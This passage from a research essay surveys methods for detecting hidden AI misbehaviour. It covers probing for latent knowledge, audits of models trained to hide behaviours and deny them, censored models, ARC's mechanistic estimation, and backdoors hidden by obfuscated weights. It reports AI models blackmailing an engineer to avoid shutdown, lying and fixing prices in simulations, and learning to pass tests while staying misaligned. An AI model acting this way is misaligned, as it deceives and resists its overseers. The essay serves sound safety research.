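Here *x* is an image with values scaled to between 0 and 1, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is the attacker's change and *L* measures the classifier's error. The notation under "max" means that no entry of *δ* may exceed 8/255. The rule averages over images and takes the worst case over changes.

Researchers had good reasons to limit the attacker to changes too small to notice, but those reasons concern tractability rather than what attackers actually do. If a change is too small to notice, the correct label should stay the same, so nobody has to look at the altered image and relabel it. The rule is also easy to write down and works well with the calculus used in training, and research groups can compare results because they all use the same rule.

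Justin Gilmer and co-authors criticised this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), arguing that most papers on defences studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security concern. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. Someone who uploads a banned video wants viewers to recognise it, but can crop it or add a border without keeping every pixel within 8 steps of the original. Gilmer and co-authors asked anyone who studies a set of rules as a security problem to give at least one convincing example of an attacker who would be bound by it, though they did not require every set of rules to match a real case.

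A common reply is that small changes are a useful first problem. Real attackers can make small changes as well as large ones, so a classifier that fails against small changes will also fail against real attackers. This defence of the rule is sound, but it has the same limitation as the Bayes-net predictor in ELK, because failure carries over to the realistic problem but success does not. Some researchers also study the rule to find out how machine vision differs from human vision, which doesn't require an attacker.

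### Which results depend on the rule

The 8/255 limit is a poor approximation of changes that don't affect the correct label. Moving a whole picture one pixel to the left leaves its content the same, but the limit forbids this if the move changes values by 255 along a sharp edge between black and white. The limit is also too loose, because it would allow an attacker to erase grey writing that is only five steps darker than the paper.

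This second kind of error affects the benchmark. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier that correctly labelled about 74 per cent of CIFAR-10 images under a standard set of attacks within the limit, then a record. The best classifiers score close to 100 per cent on unaltered images. The team predicted, from how scores rose with computing power, that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90 per cent. They then showed people altered images that had fooled their classifier, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent, because some of the images no longer showed what their labels said. The remaining gap of about 10 percentage points below a perfect score is therefore largely an artefact of the rule.

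A ranking of classifiers can also be an artefact of the chosen limit on the size of a change. In an invented example, classifier A labels 70 per cent of images correctly under attack when the limit is 8 and 30 per cent when it is 16, while classifier B scores 65 and 50 per cent. The ranking depends on the limit, and there is no principled reason to prefer either one. Minimum-norm attacks, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines into ensembles, need no such limit because they search for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image. The researcher still has to choose how to measure the size of a change. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh showed in 2019 that making a classifier more resistant to one kind of small change can make it less resistant to another.

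The reported scores are not true worst cases either. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values, and each can take up to 17 whole-number values within the limit, so there are up to about 10<sup>3,780</sup> permitted versions of a single picture. Researchers can't check them all, so they run an attack algorithm that searches for a version that fools the classifier. If the algorithm succeeds on 26 per cent of the images, the worst-case accuracy is at most 74 per cent, and a better algorithm might lower that bound. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that inconsistent testing can create a false sense of security, and introduces a measure of how close each attack comes to the best one found by any method.

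Making a classifier robust under this rule lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, a trade-off that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls fundamental. As with the needlessly expensive bridge, a hospital that used such a classifier might accept more mistakes on normal scans in return for protection against an attack that nobody would carry out.

Both definitions are far simpler than reality, so simplicity alone doesn't explain why cryptographers have had more success. The encryption definition limits the attacker's resources, and real attackers can't escape that limit, but they can ignore the pixel rule, which limits the form of the attack. The encryption game also has a right answer, which the referee sets by tossing a coin. The right answer for an image is whatever a person would see in it. Nobody can write that down as a formula, so researchers used closeness to the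 original image instead, and many of the artefacts come from this substitution.

Better rules are hard to find for the same reason. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) calls small changes to images a "toy" problem and says that progress on it has still been slow, often because of poor evaluations. Researchers have since moved on to attacks on language models, where the threat is real. An attacker can type anything, without staying close to an original text, and people often disagree about whether the model's answer was harmful. The paper argues that these new problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, and warns that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress.

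## Tests on trained models: what calibration shows and where it fails

A human simulator can fit the same labels as a direct translator, but this does not show which of the two training would produce. Since 2022, researchers have studied trained language models to find out. Like economists who calibrate a model economy, they replace guesses with measurements and must choose which population to measure.

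### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read what a model knows from its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They wanted to avoid labels because labels contain human mistakes. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and ran both through the model. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the activations, then gave the statements probabilities *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> of being true. To find the best probe, they minimised the average over all questions of

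$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises uncertainty. A probe that assigns the two statements probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01, one that assigns 0.5 to each scores 0.25, and one that assigns 0.9 to each scores 1.45. Burns and colleagues named the method contrast-consistent search (CCS). They expected few features of a model's activations other than truth to satisfy both terms.

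Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7 per cent. The averages exclude a sixth model because it had already been trained on most of the datasets. CCS does not identify which end of its scale means "true", so its reported accuracy uses whichever reading scored better.

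The result closest to ELK came from prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. One model, UnifiedQA, imitated the mistakes, and its accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is how a direct translator should behave, but the evidence comes from one model because the misleading questions had little effect on most of the others.

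Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the reasoning behind CCS was wrong. If *h* is 1 when a question has some yes-or-no feature and 0 when it does not, a probe with *p*<sup>+</sup> = *h* and *p*<sup>−</sup> = 1 − *h* scores exactly zero, the best possible. Probes for "the answer is yes", "most people think the answer is yes" and "the question contains a comma" therefore score equally well, as do the two reporters in ELK. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their proof does not show that training would find a probe for anything other than the correct answer, and the ELK argument has the same gap.

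Their experiments help fill the gap. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Two simpler label-free methods sorted the reviews by the added word. CCS did the same on many of its runs, which differed only in their random starting values.

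Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random word with the opinion of "Alice", whom the prompt described as an expert that everyone copies. All the methods predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies and right answers about everything else, but left out her view on the final question. When that question was about a company, almost half of the CCS runs predicted the wrong answer she would have given. The simpler methods mostly predicted the correct answer.

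So a method that looks for knowledge can find someone's opinion instead. This falls short of demonstrating the human simulator, because the researchers planted the opinion. They note that in the first Alice experiment the probe may only have checked whether two words in the prompt matched. But they expect methods developed after CCS to have the same problem. To predict what people write, a language model has to represent the beliefs of many groups and individuals, and those beliefs are about as consistent as knowledge is.

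Probes work considerably better when they are trained with labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models, one for each pairing of eight base models with twelve datasets. Each model was trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

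Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on the right answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method tested scored 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. CCS closed 54 per cent of that gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, and 15 per cent when it used all the questions, as its inventors intended.

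In these models, a probe trained on easy cases with honest outputs mostly still gave correct answers where the model's own output was false. This agrees with ARC's expectation that straightforward training would work on small problems. But the test was undemanding, because the models had learned the right answers under Alice's name, and the "hard" questions were the hardest quarter of an ordinary dataset, not questions beyond human ability.

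### Three challenges

Label-free methods have improved since CCS. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, matched training on human labels in tests of common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that standard datasets like these were too tidy. Working with Anthropic, they built datasets with three kinds of untidiness that they expected in real use, described in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

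The tests covered methods that use no labels and methods that use labels only from a much easier task. The label-free methods included CCS and a prompting method in which the model labels some examples, then answers again with those labels in its prompt. The main easy-to-hard method trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

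| Challenge | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something is more prominent than truth | Maths solutions, with a character agreeing with one of each pair at random | Most methods lose more than 10 percentage points |
| | The same, with extra punctuation instead | Most change by less than 5 points |
| | The same, with a changed tense instead | Most change by less than 2 points |
| | Political statements, with a prompt that asks whether they are factually correct | Nearly all methods sort by political leaning instead |
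| Training examples are nearly all of one kind | Computer commands, of which 99 or 100 per cent are safe | No label-free method ranks malicious commands above safe ones more than 75 per cent of the time |
| Some questions have no definite answer | Maths solutions mixed with political value judgements | All methods are about as confident about politics as about maths |

The probe trained on number comparisons did better with the commands only in the larger model, where it reached 87 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in the smaller one. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues explain that label-free methods did poorly even with equal numbers of safe and malicious commands, partly because they picked up features such as the length of the answer. On the mixed questions, the prompting method marked every politically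 liberal answer as correct.

The "two hopes" were to combine many probes and to mix label-free training with easy labelled examples. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably on all three challenges. For instance, combining probes fixed the failure on the political statements, but not on a similar test where methods had to detect sexually explicit comments and most methods detected toxic ones instead.

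The agreeing character most closely matches an ELK counterexample, since a method that follows it reports what somebody believes. But the proposed reasons for the failure differ. Christiano and colleagues argued that simulating a person might be simpler than translating the predictor, while Canavan and colleagues suggest that an opinion may stand out more in the activations. Their second challenge resembles none of ARC's counterexamples, although anyone trying to catch rare sabotage will have mostly harmless examples to learn from. Their third lies outside the ELK game, whose rules require an unambiguously wrong answer.

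Canavan and colleagues admit that some of their data are unrealistic. Some methods failed the third test because they learned to tell maths from politics, which would be less of a problem if the questions were more alike. They also did not study models that deliberately interfere with the probe. They warn mainly that a developer would use these methods where nobody has the right answers, so a failure might go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

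### Models that researchers build to misbehave

To test a method for detecting bad behaviour, researchers need models that behave badly in a known way, so they usually train some. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by inspecting its activations. It is hard to know whether these methods would work as well on a model that acquired its secret some other way.

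Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, give the best evidence on this question because they trained the same behaviours into models in several ways. They started from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They taught each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, using two methods. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI investigator then questioned each one with various tools and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

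The investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2 per cent of the time on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. Both groups had the same behaviours, so the difference comes from how the researchers built the models.

The ranking of tools changed too. Tools that inspect a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training against confession. The best tool overall had the model continue raw text. With it, the investigator found the behaviour more than 80 per cent of the time in models trained on documents, unsurprisingly, since those models had learned their behaviour from raw text. One model was trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers,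 and when the investigator had it write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. These were traces of the training examples, which a model with a naturally acquired bias might not have.

A conclusion such as "internal tools help" is therefore an artefact of how researchers build the test models. Sheshadri and colleagues draw much the same lesson and recommend testing on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble. They also warn that a behaviour installed by narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually.

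The bias can also go the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared built models with the ordinary models they came from. Two of the built models were equally likely to show a planted quirk about baking cakes, but one could no longer hold a normal conversation and kept repeating itself. Across 19 built models, a simple tool for reading activations worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, so damage from careless training had made the tool look worse than it was.

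Experiments that train models to misbehave also need a harmless comparison. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that after training on a harmless set of aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) counted as misaligned. An earlier experiment with deliberately bad code had found 4.0 per cent. Some of the misalignment that seems to come from malicious data may therefore come from narrow training in general.

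### Models that nobody built as test cases

Some models give false answers even though safety researchers did not train them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models, tested on 90 questions, often stated falsehoods about these subjects but sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently had the information. Several methods, including training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, made the answers more truthful, but none removed all the falsehoods. The best methods also worked on larger models. Asking the same model to judge its own answers detected falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored model.

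This is better evidence than a planted secret because the falsehoods came from a developer's ordinary training of a model for public use, but it covers only one kind of falsehood. The researchers also selected the questions from a pool of 960 for low accuracy, so their results show how well the methods work on difficult cases but not how often the models mislead people.

Other researchers construct test situations instead of modifying the model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In a business simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations after being told to maximise profit. Nobody had implanted these behaviours, so the experiments show that ordinary training can produce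 them. To estimate how often the behaviours occur in use, we would also need to know how often users create such situations.

### A hypothesis about which agents training yields

Nobody can sample models that don't exist yet, but a theory of what training does might predict them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the source of the price-fixing example, proposes such a theory. In this theory, a language model first learns to predict text, which requires imitating the people and fictional characters in it. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with.

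On this view, we can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant malicious in other ways too. If the prompts ask for flawed code, writing it is just obedient, and researchers have found that the wider harm goes away. The theory explains both results, and few other theories would have predicted the second.

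If the theory is right, it shrinks the uncertainty set. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than alien drives. The theory also suggests a measure for Carlsmith's counting argument, in which each possible goal is weighted by how well it suits the characters in the training text. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, its continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal, and think it came from stories about AI.

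The theory has both good and bad implications for ELK. A model that represents things in terms of human characters probably uses many human concepts, which would keep the direct translator short. But such a model is also very good at predicting what a person would believe, which is the ability the human simulator needs.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. It gave the preferred result a probability of 88 per cent and the other 1 per cent. Before its later training, the same network usually gave close to even odds across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had apparently influenced text that was meant to be the user's. Networks can also learn to pursue goals without imitating a character, as those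 that learn chess and Go by playing against themselves do, and this may matter more as developers put more computing power into later training. The evidence from inside networks may also be biased, because the parts researchers can interpret may mostly be those that imitate people.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Even a perfectly representative sample says little about very rare failures. Suppose a developer tests a model 3,000 times, independently, and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when

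$$p = 1-0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is below ten in a million.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the model is not a schemer, and that the developer recognises every failure. If half the failures go unnoticed, the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent.

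The strength of the evidence also depends on what the tests sample. Suppose the developer trains three models by the same process and tests each one 1,000 times. If some models are consistently bad and others are fine, the developer has made only three observations of the training process. Even if all three models are good, the process could, at the same level of confidence, produce bad ones up to 63 per cent of the time.

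Sampling is much better at showing that a feared failure is common than that it is rare. If 30 of the 3,000 tests fail, the failure rate is about 1 per cent, and no more tests are needed to establish that there is a problem. For rare failures, ARC is trying to estimate the rate from a network's weights, without sampling.

### Training against the test

The second limit on calibration is that a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment is 5 per cent minus half of any inflation that people did not expect. People expect 2 per cent inflation, and in years when it happens to reach 4 per cent, unemployment is 4 per cent. An economist might conclude from these years that two more points of inflation lower unemployment by one point.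 The government then aims for 4 per cent inflation every year, people come to expect it, and unemployment goes back to 5 per cent, even though the original measurement was accurate.

Tests of AI models can fail in the same way. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are misaligned, and that a test catches 90 of them and never raises a false alarm. If the developer discards those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 are misaligned, or 1.1 per cent. Suppose the developer instead trains the 90 until they pass, which makes 45 of them aligned, while the other 45 only learn to pass the test. All 1,000 models now pass and 55 are misaligned, or 5.5 per cent. Training has reduced the number of misaligned models from 100 to 55, but a developer who still relies on the 1.1 per cent figure will underestimate the risk by a factor of five, and the test can no longer detect any of the 55.

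Sheshadri and colleagues produced something like this on purpose by training models not to confess to hidden behaviours, while leaving those behaviours in place. Kutasov and colleagues found a milder version in experiments on older Claude models. Training on cases that resembled one test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise other people on ethical dilemmas was less like the test, but it reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

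Developers can protect some tests by never training against them. This helps less than it seems to, because a developer who trains several models and releases the one that does best on those tests is still selecting for passing them.

Lucas wanted economists to base predictions on things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and available technology. The persona selection model is a similar attempt for AI, since it predicts how a model's behaviour should change when the training changes. Its success with requests for insecure code is the right kind of evidence, because it concerns the effect of an intervention and not just a correlation among existing models. Nobody knows yet whether the persona selection model will hold for much heavier training.

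### What a counterexample cannot rank

A worst-case theorist avoids the sampling limit, because a counterexample needs no sample. An argument that covers every plausible model would also still hold if training changed. But the theorist has no data on which failures matter, which a developer with limited time would want to know. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem applies equally to every yes-or-no feature, so it gives no reason to worry more about an agreeing character than about a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues found that the first usually causes a drop of more than 10 percentage points and the second a drop of less than 2.

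Measurement can also show that a failure doesn't happen even though there was a plausible argument for expecting it. Before CCS searches for truth, it removes the average difference between statements ending in "yes" and those ending in "no". If every solution in the training data is wrong, every "yes" is false and every "no" is true, so this step should also remove the information about truth. Canavan and colleagues were surprised to find that CCS did at least as well with such data as with a balanced set. The same argument applies when every solution is right, and in that case CCS did perform significantly worse.

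## Mechanistic estimators at the Alignment Research Center: from average cases to trained models

In its 2021 report, ARC looked for a reporter that would answer honestly whatever the predictor was like. But by 2025 it was working mainly on estimating, from a network's weights, how often the network will behave catastrophically. A developer could use such an estimate to train against failures too rare to turn up in tests.

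*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple training scheme. A developer builds a detector that classifies an AI's outputs as catastrophic or not, perhaps by having many copies of a trusted model investigate each one. One process then searches for the kinds of input that most often lead to flagged outputs, while another adjusts the AI so that those inputs lead to fewer. Both processes require estimates of the probability that the detector flags an output, and random testing is a very slow way to estimate a tiny probability.

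Suppose the detector fires only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10<sup>−18</sup>. A developer would need about 10<sup>18</sup> random tests to measure that directly, but only about three million to measure the conditions separately.

The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single hidden plan in the model caused all three, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center describes the goal as breaking a terrifying object into pieces that can't conspire. Analysing one neuron at a time would not achieve this, because any deception would be in the interactions between neurons.

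ARC doesn't expect people to understand the resulting explanations. An explanation might be as long and unreadable as the network, and an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

Sampling is hard to beat because it works equally well however complicated the network is. If a developer runs the network on *N* random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by *N*. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate in the same time.

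The average-case form concerns networks with random weights. For any architecture *M*, there should be an estimator *G* that reads the weights *θ*, takes about as long as *N* runs of the network, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(G(\theta,N)-\mu_\theta)^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(x)\big]$$

where *μ*<sub>θ</sub> is the network's true average output. The averages over *θ* allow the estimator to do badly on a few unusual networks.

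The estimator must also be mechanistic, since otherwise sampling would trivially satisfy the principle. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether for individual neurons or whole networks. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, for example, ARC would not conclude that they are correlated in general.

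Winer illustrates the rule with a problem in number theory. Let *λ*(*i*) be +1 if *i* has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Since 10 = 2 × 5 has two prime factors, *λ*(10) is +1, and since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, *λ*(12) is −1. The problem is to estimate the average of *λ* over the whole numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about 1.07 billion.

Suppose we test 1,000 of these numbers and the values add up to 40. Sampling assumes that the untested numbers resemble the tested ones, so it estimates the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. The mechanistic estimate assumes instead that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that the values are independent. We then expect the untested numbers to add nothing to the total of 40, so the estimated average is 40/2<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.00000004.

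The mechanistic estimate is much better here. If the values behave like coin tosses, their average over a billion numbers will typically be about 0.00003 away from zero, whereas an average of 1,000 random values will typically be wrong by about 0.03. (We may still choose the 1,000 numbers at random. The rule only forbids treating them as representative.)

When Winer wrote, nobody had proved that the values are uncorrelated in this way, but he noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude on 20 November 2026, and two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The hypothesis implies that the sum of the values moves away from zero hardly faster than a sum of coin tosses would, which is enough for this estimate, though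 it doesn't imply that the values are independent in every sense. For decades, mathematicians had widely assumed that the hypothesis was true, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out, so they could have trusted the estimate long before they could prove it. ARC is looking for estimates like this, which rest on plausible assumptions and can be used without a proof.

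Plausible assumptions can also be badly wrong. The table compares *λ* with a function that returns +1 for every number, again after 1,000 tests:

| Function | True average | Sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* | Very close to 0 | 0.04 | 0.00000004 |
| Always +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0000009 |

An estimator that follows ARC's rule will give an estimate near zero for the second function even after a thousand straight results of +1. ARC accepts this because it believes that such a function always has a short explanation, and that the estimator needs to be given that explanation to do better.

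### Results on random networks

For a single artificial neuron, a mechanistic estimate can be calculated with simple calculus. Suppose the neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and the input follows a standard normal distribution. Its average output is then exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. Deeper networks are harder because the outputs of one layer, which become the inputs to the next, are correlated and no longer normally distributed.

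In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) deal with this by keeping an approximate description of each layer. The description includes the average output of each neuron and how pairs of neurons vary together, and more detailed versions add similar statistics for groups of three or four. The algorithm computes each layer's description from the weights and the previous layer's description, without running any inputs through the network.

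Wu and colleagues prove that their best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the width (the number of neurons in a layer). The proof covers sufficiently wide random networks of a fixed depth, with polynomial functions in place of the usual neurons, and it requires a fairly accurate estimate. In experiments with ordinary neurons and a width of 256, sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as much computation to match the best versions on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as much with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. A small share of the operations took most of the running time, and Wu and colleagues think they could speed these up with more work.

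The experiment on rare events is closest to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer of neurons so that each neuron's output showed only whether its input exceeded 3, which made some outputs very rare. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their estimates were within 30 per cent for events as rare as one in 570,000. That many samples would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such an event, and a single occurrence would make the estimated probability a hundred times too high.

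*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods for random logic problems and random matrices. But nobody deploys a random network, and Edelman's warning about random matrices applies here too. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest it may have been less efficient because their guarantees no longer hold once a network is partly trained.

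ARC is deliberately starting with the easier problem. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 for better estimates, again on random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### Coincidences and advice

To extend its estimators from random networks to trained ones, ARC relies on the no-coincidence principle, a name it takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The principle is that if something would be an outrageous coincidence in a random object, there must be a reason for it. ARC adds that it should be possible to state the reason fairly briefly.

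The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this precise for reversible circuits, which turn 3*n* bits into another 3*n* bits and never give two inputs the same output. When *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We should expect about a thousand such cases, and the chance of finding none is around 10<sup>−445</sup>. ARC conjectures that whenever a circuit has no such cases, some reasonably short advice would let an efficient checker distinguish it from nearly all random circuits. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

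The main evidence for the principle is that mathematicians have usually managed to explain surprising patterns. A theorist who worked at ARC until January 2025 thought the Hadamard conjecture might be an exception. The conjecture is that for every multiple of four there is a square table with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Most mathematicians expected it to be true, but he and his colleagues had not found a simple argument for it.

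ARC's stronger form of the matching sampling principle covers every possible setting of a network's weights. For each setting, there should be advice, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets the estimator match sampling. Advice that just stated the network's average output would satisfy this trivially, so Neyman and colleagues require the same advice to work for randomly chosen questions about the network.

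This version takes the worst case over networks but averages over questions. The idea is that an unusual network may be a typical member of some narrower family, which the advice specifies. Winer calls it an attempt to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones. If it worked, a theorist would not need to know how often training produces each kind of network, because the advice would describe the developer's particular network.

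It is not clear what the advice should look like. Winer's example is AlphaZero, an AI that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed would specify its weights completely, but getting the weights from it would require repeating the whole training. He suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and Winer writes that continued failure "will be a huge red flag".

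### Obfuscated weights

Usable advice might not exist if it has to be found after training. A well-known reason to think so is indistinguishability obfuscation, which most cryptographers believe is possible. It scrambles programs so that if two equally long programs always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network could be hopeless.

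Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of a certain enormous number. A developer who cannot factorise the number will never trigger the misbehaviour in a test. An analyst might still notice from ordinary weights that the model checks for these factors, but if the weights are scrambled, the analyst might be unable to tell that the model checks for anything.

This is a typical breaker's counterexample. Someone could produce such weights deliberately, but that does not show that gradient descent is likely to. ARC plans to watch the training process and record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, before anything could hide it, rather than rely on the scenario being improbable. If the model learned, for instance, that some chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, that fact would go into the advice, so the estimator would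 have it even if no human knew about the danger.

Neyman and colleagues conjecture that an algorithm running alongside training could find the advice in about the same time that training takes. That would double the cost, which they call "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe", but it would hardly be competitive by Christiano's original standard. The plan also requires access from the beginning of training, so if a company were still adding training to a model it had first trained years earlier, ARC might have to ask it to start again.

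By 2025, Neyman and colleagues had made partial progress on trained networks, but only on those with a single, very wide hidden layer in which training adjusted only the final set of weights. The method that works for random networks probably fails even in this case, because the statistics it leaves out can become the most important ones during training.

### What ARC is willing to measure

A network's behaviour also depends on its inputs, and nobody can deduce from the weights how often people ask for help with homework. ARC wants to analyse the model's parameters without trusting samples, because gradient descent has optimised them to look good to us, and possibly to fool us. It is content to measure the parameters that describe the world, which have not been optimised in this way.

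Suppose we have worked out from the weights that a network fails whenever its input exceeds 4.75. The inputs follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually zero, so the true failure rate is about one in a million. From 10,000 inputs we can estimate the mean to within about 0.01. The failure rate we calculate from that estimate will be accurate to about 5 per cent. If we had counted failures among the same 10,000 inputs instead, we would probably have seen none.

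The calculation assumes that the normal distribution holds far beyond the inputs we have seen. If one input in 100,000 came from some other source and always exceeded 4.75, the true failure rate would be eleven times our estimate, and our sample would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no such input. Cartwright's complaint could apply again here, because ARC needs some assumption about the form of the data, and one chosen for convenience could determine the answer for exactly the rare events that matter.

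The division of labour still makes good sense, because it follows Shlegeris's distinction between an adversary and an unlucky draw and treats only the part that might be adversarial as an adversary. Winer mentions data poisoning as an exception. Other AI systems are a harder case, because they supply some of a model's inputs and training has optimised them too. ARC's approach would presumably require explaining those systems as well, as Christiano says it would for predicting the winner of a chess game between two AIs.

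### Objections from inside ARC

The theorist who raised the Hadamard conjecture joined ARC in October 2023. After leaving, he published a detailed account of why he thought ARC's plan would fail. He put the chance of the full plan working at roughly zero, while his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 per cent. Christiano replied to several of his objections in 2026.

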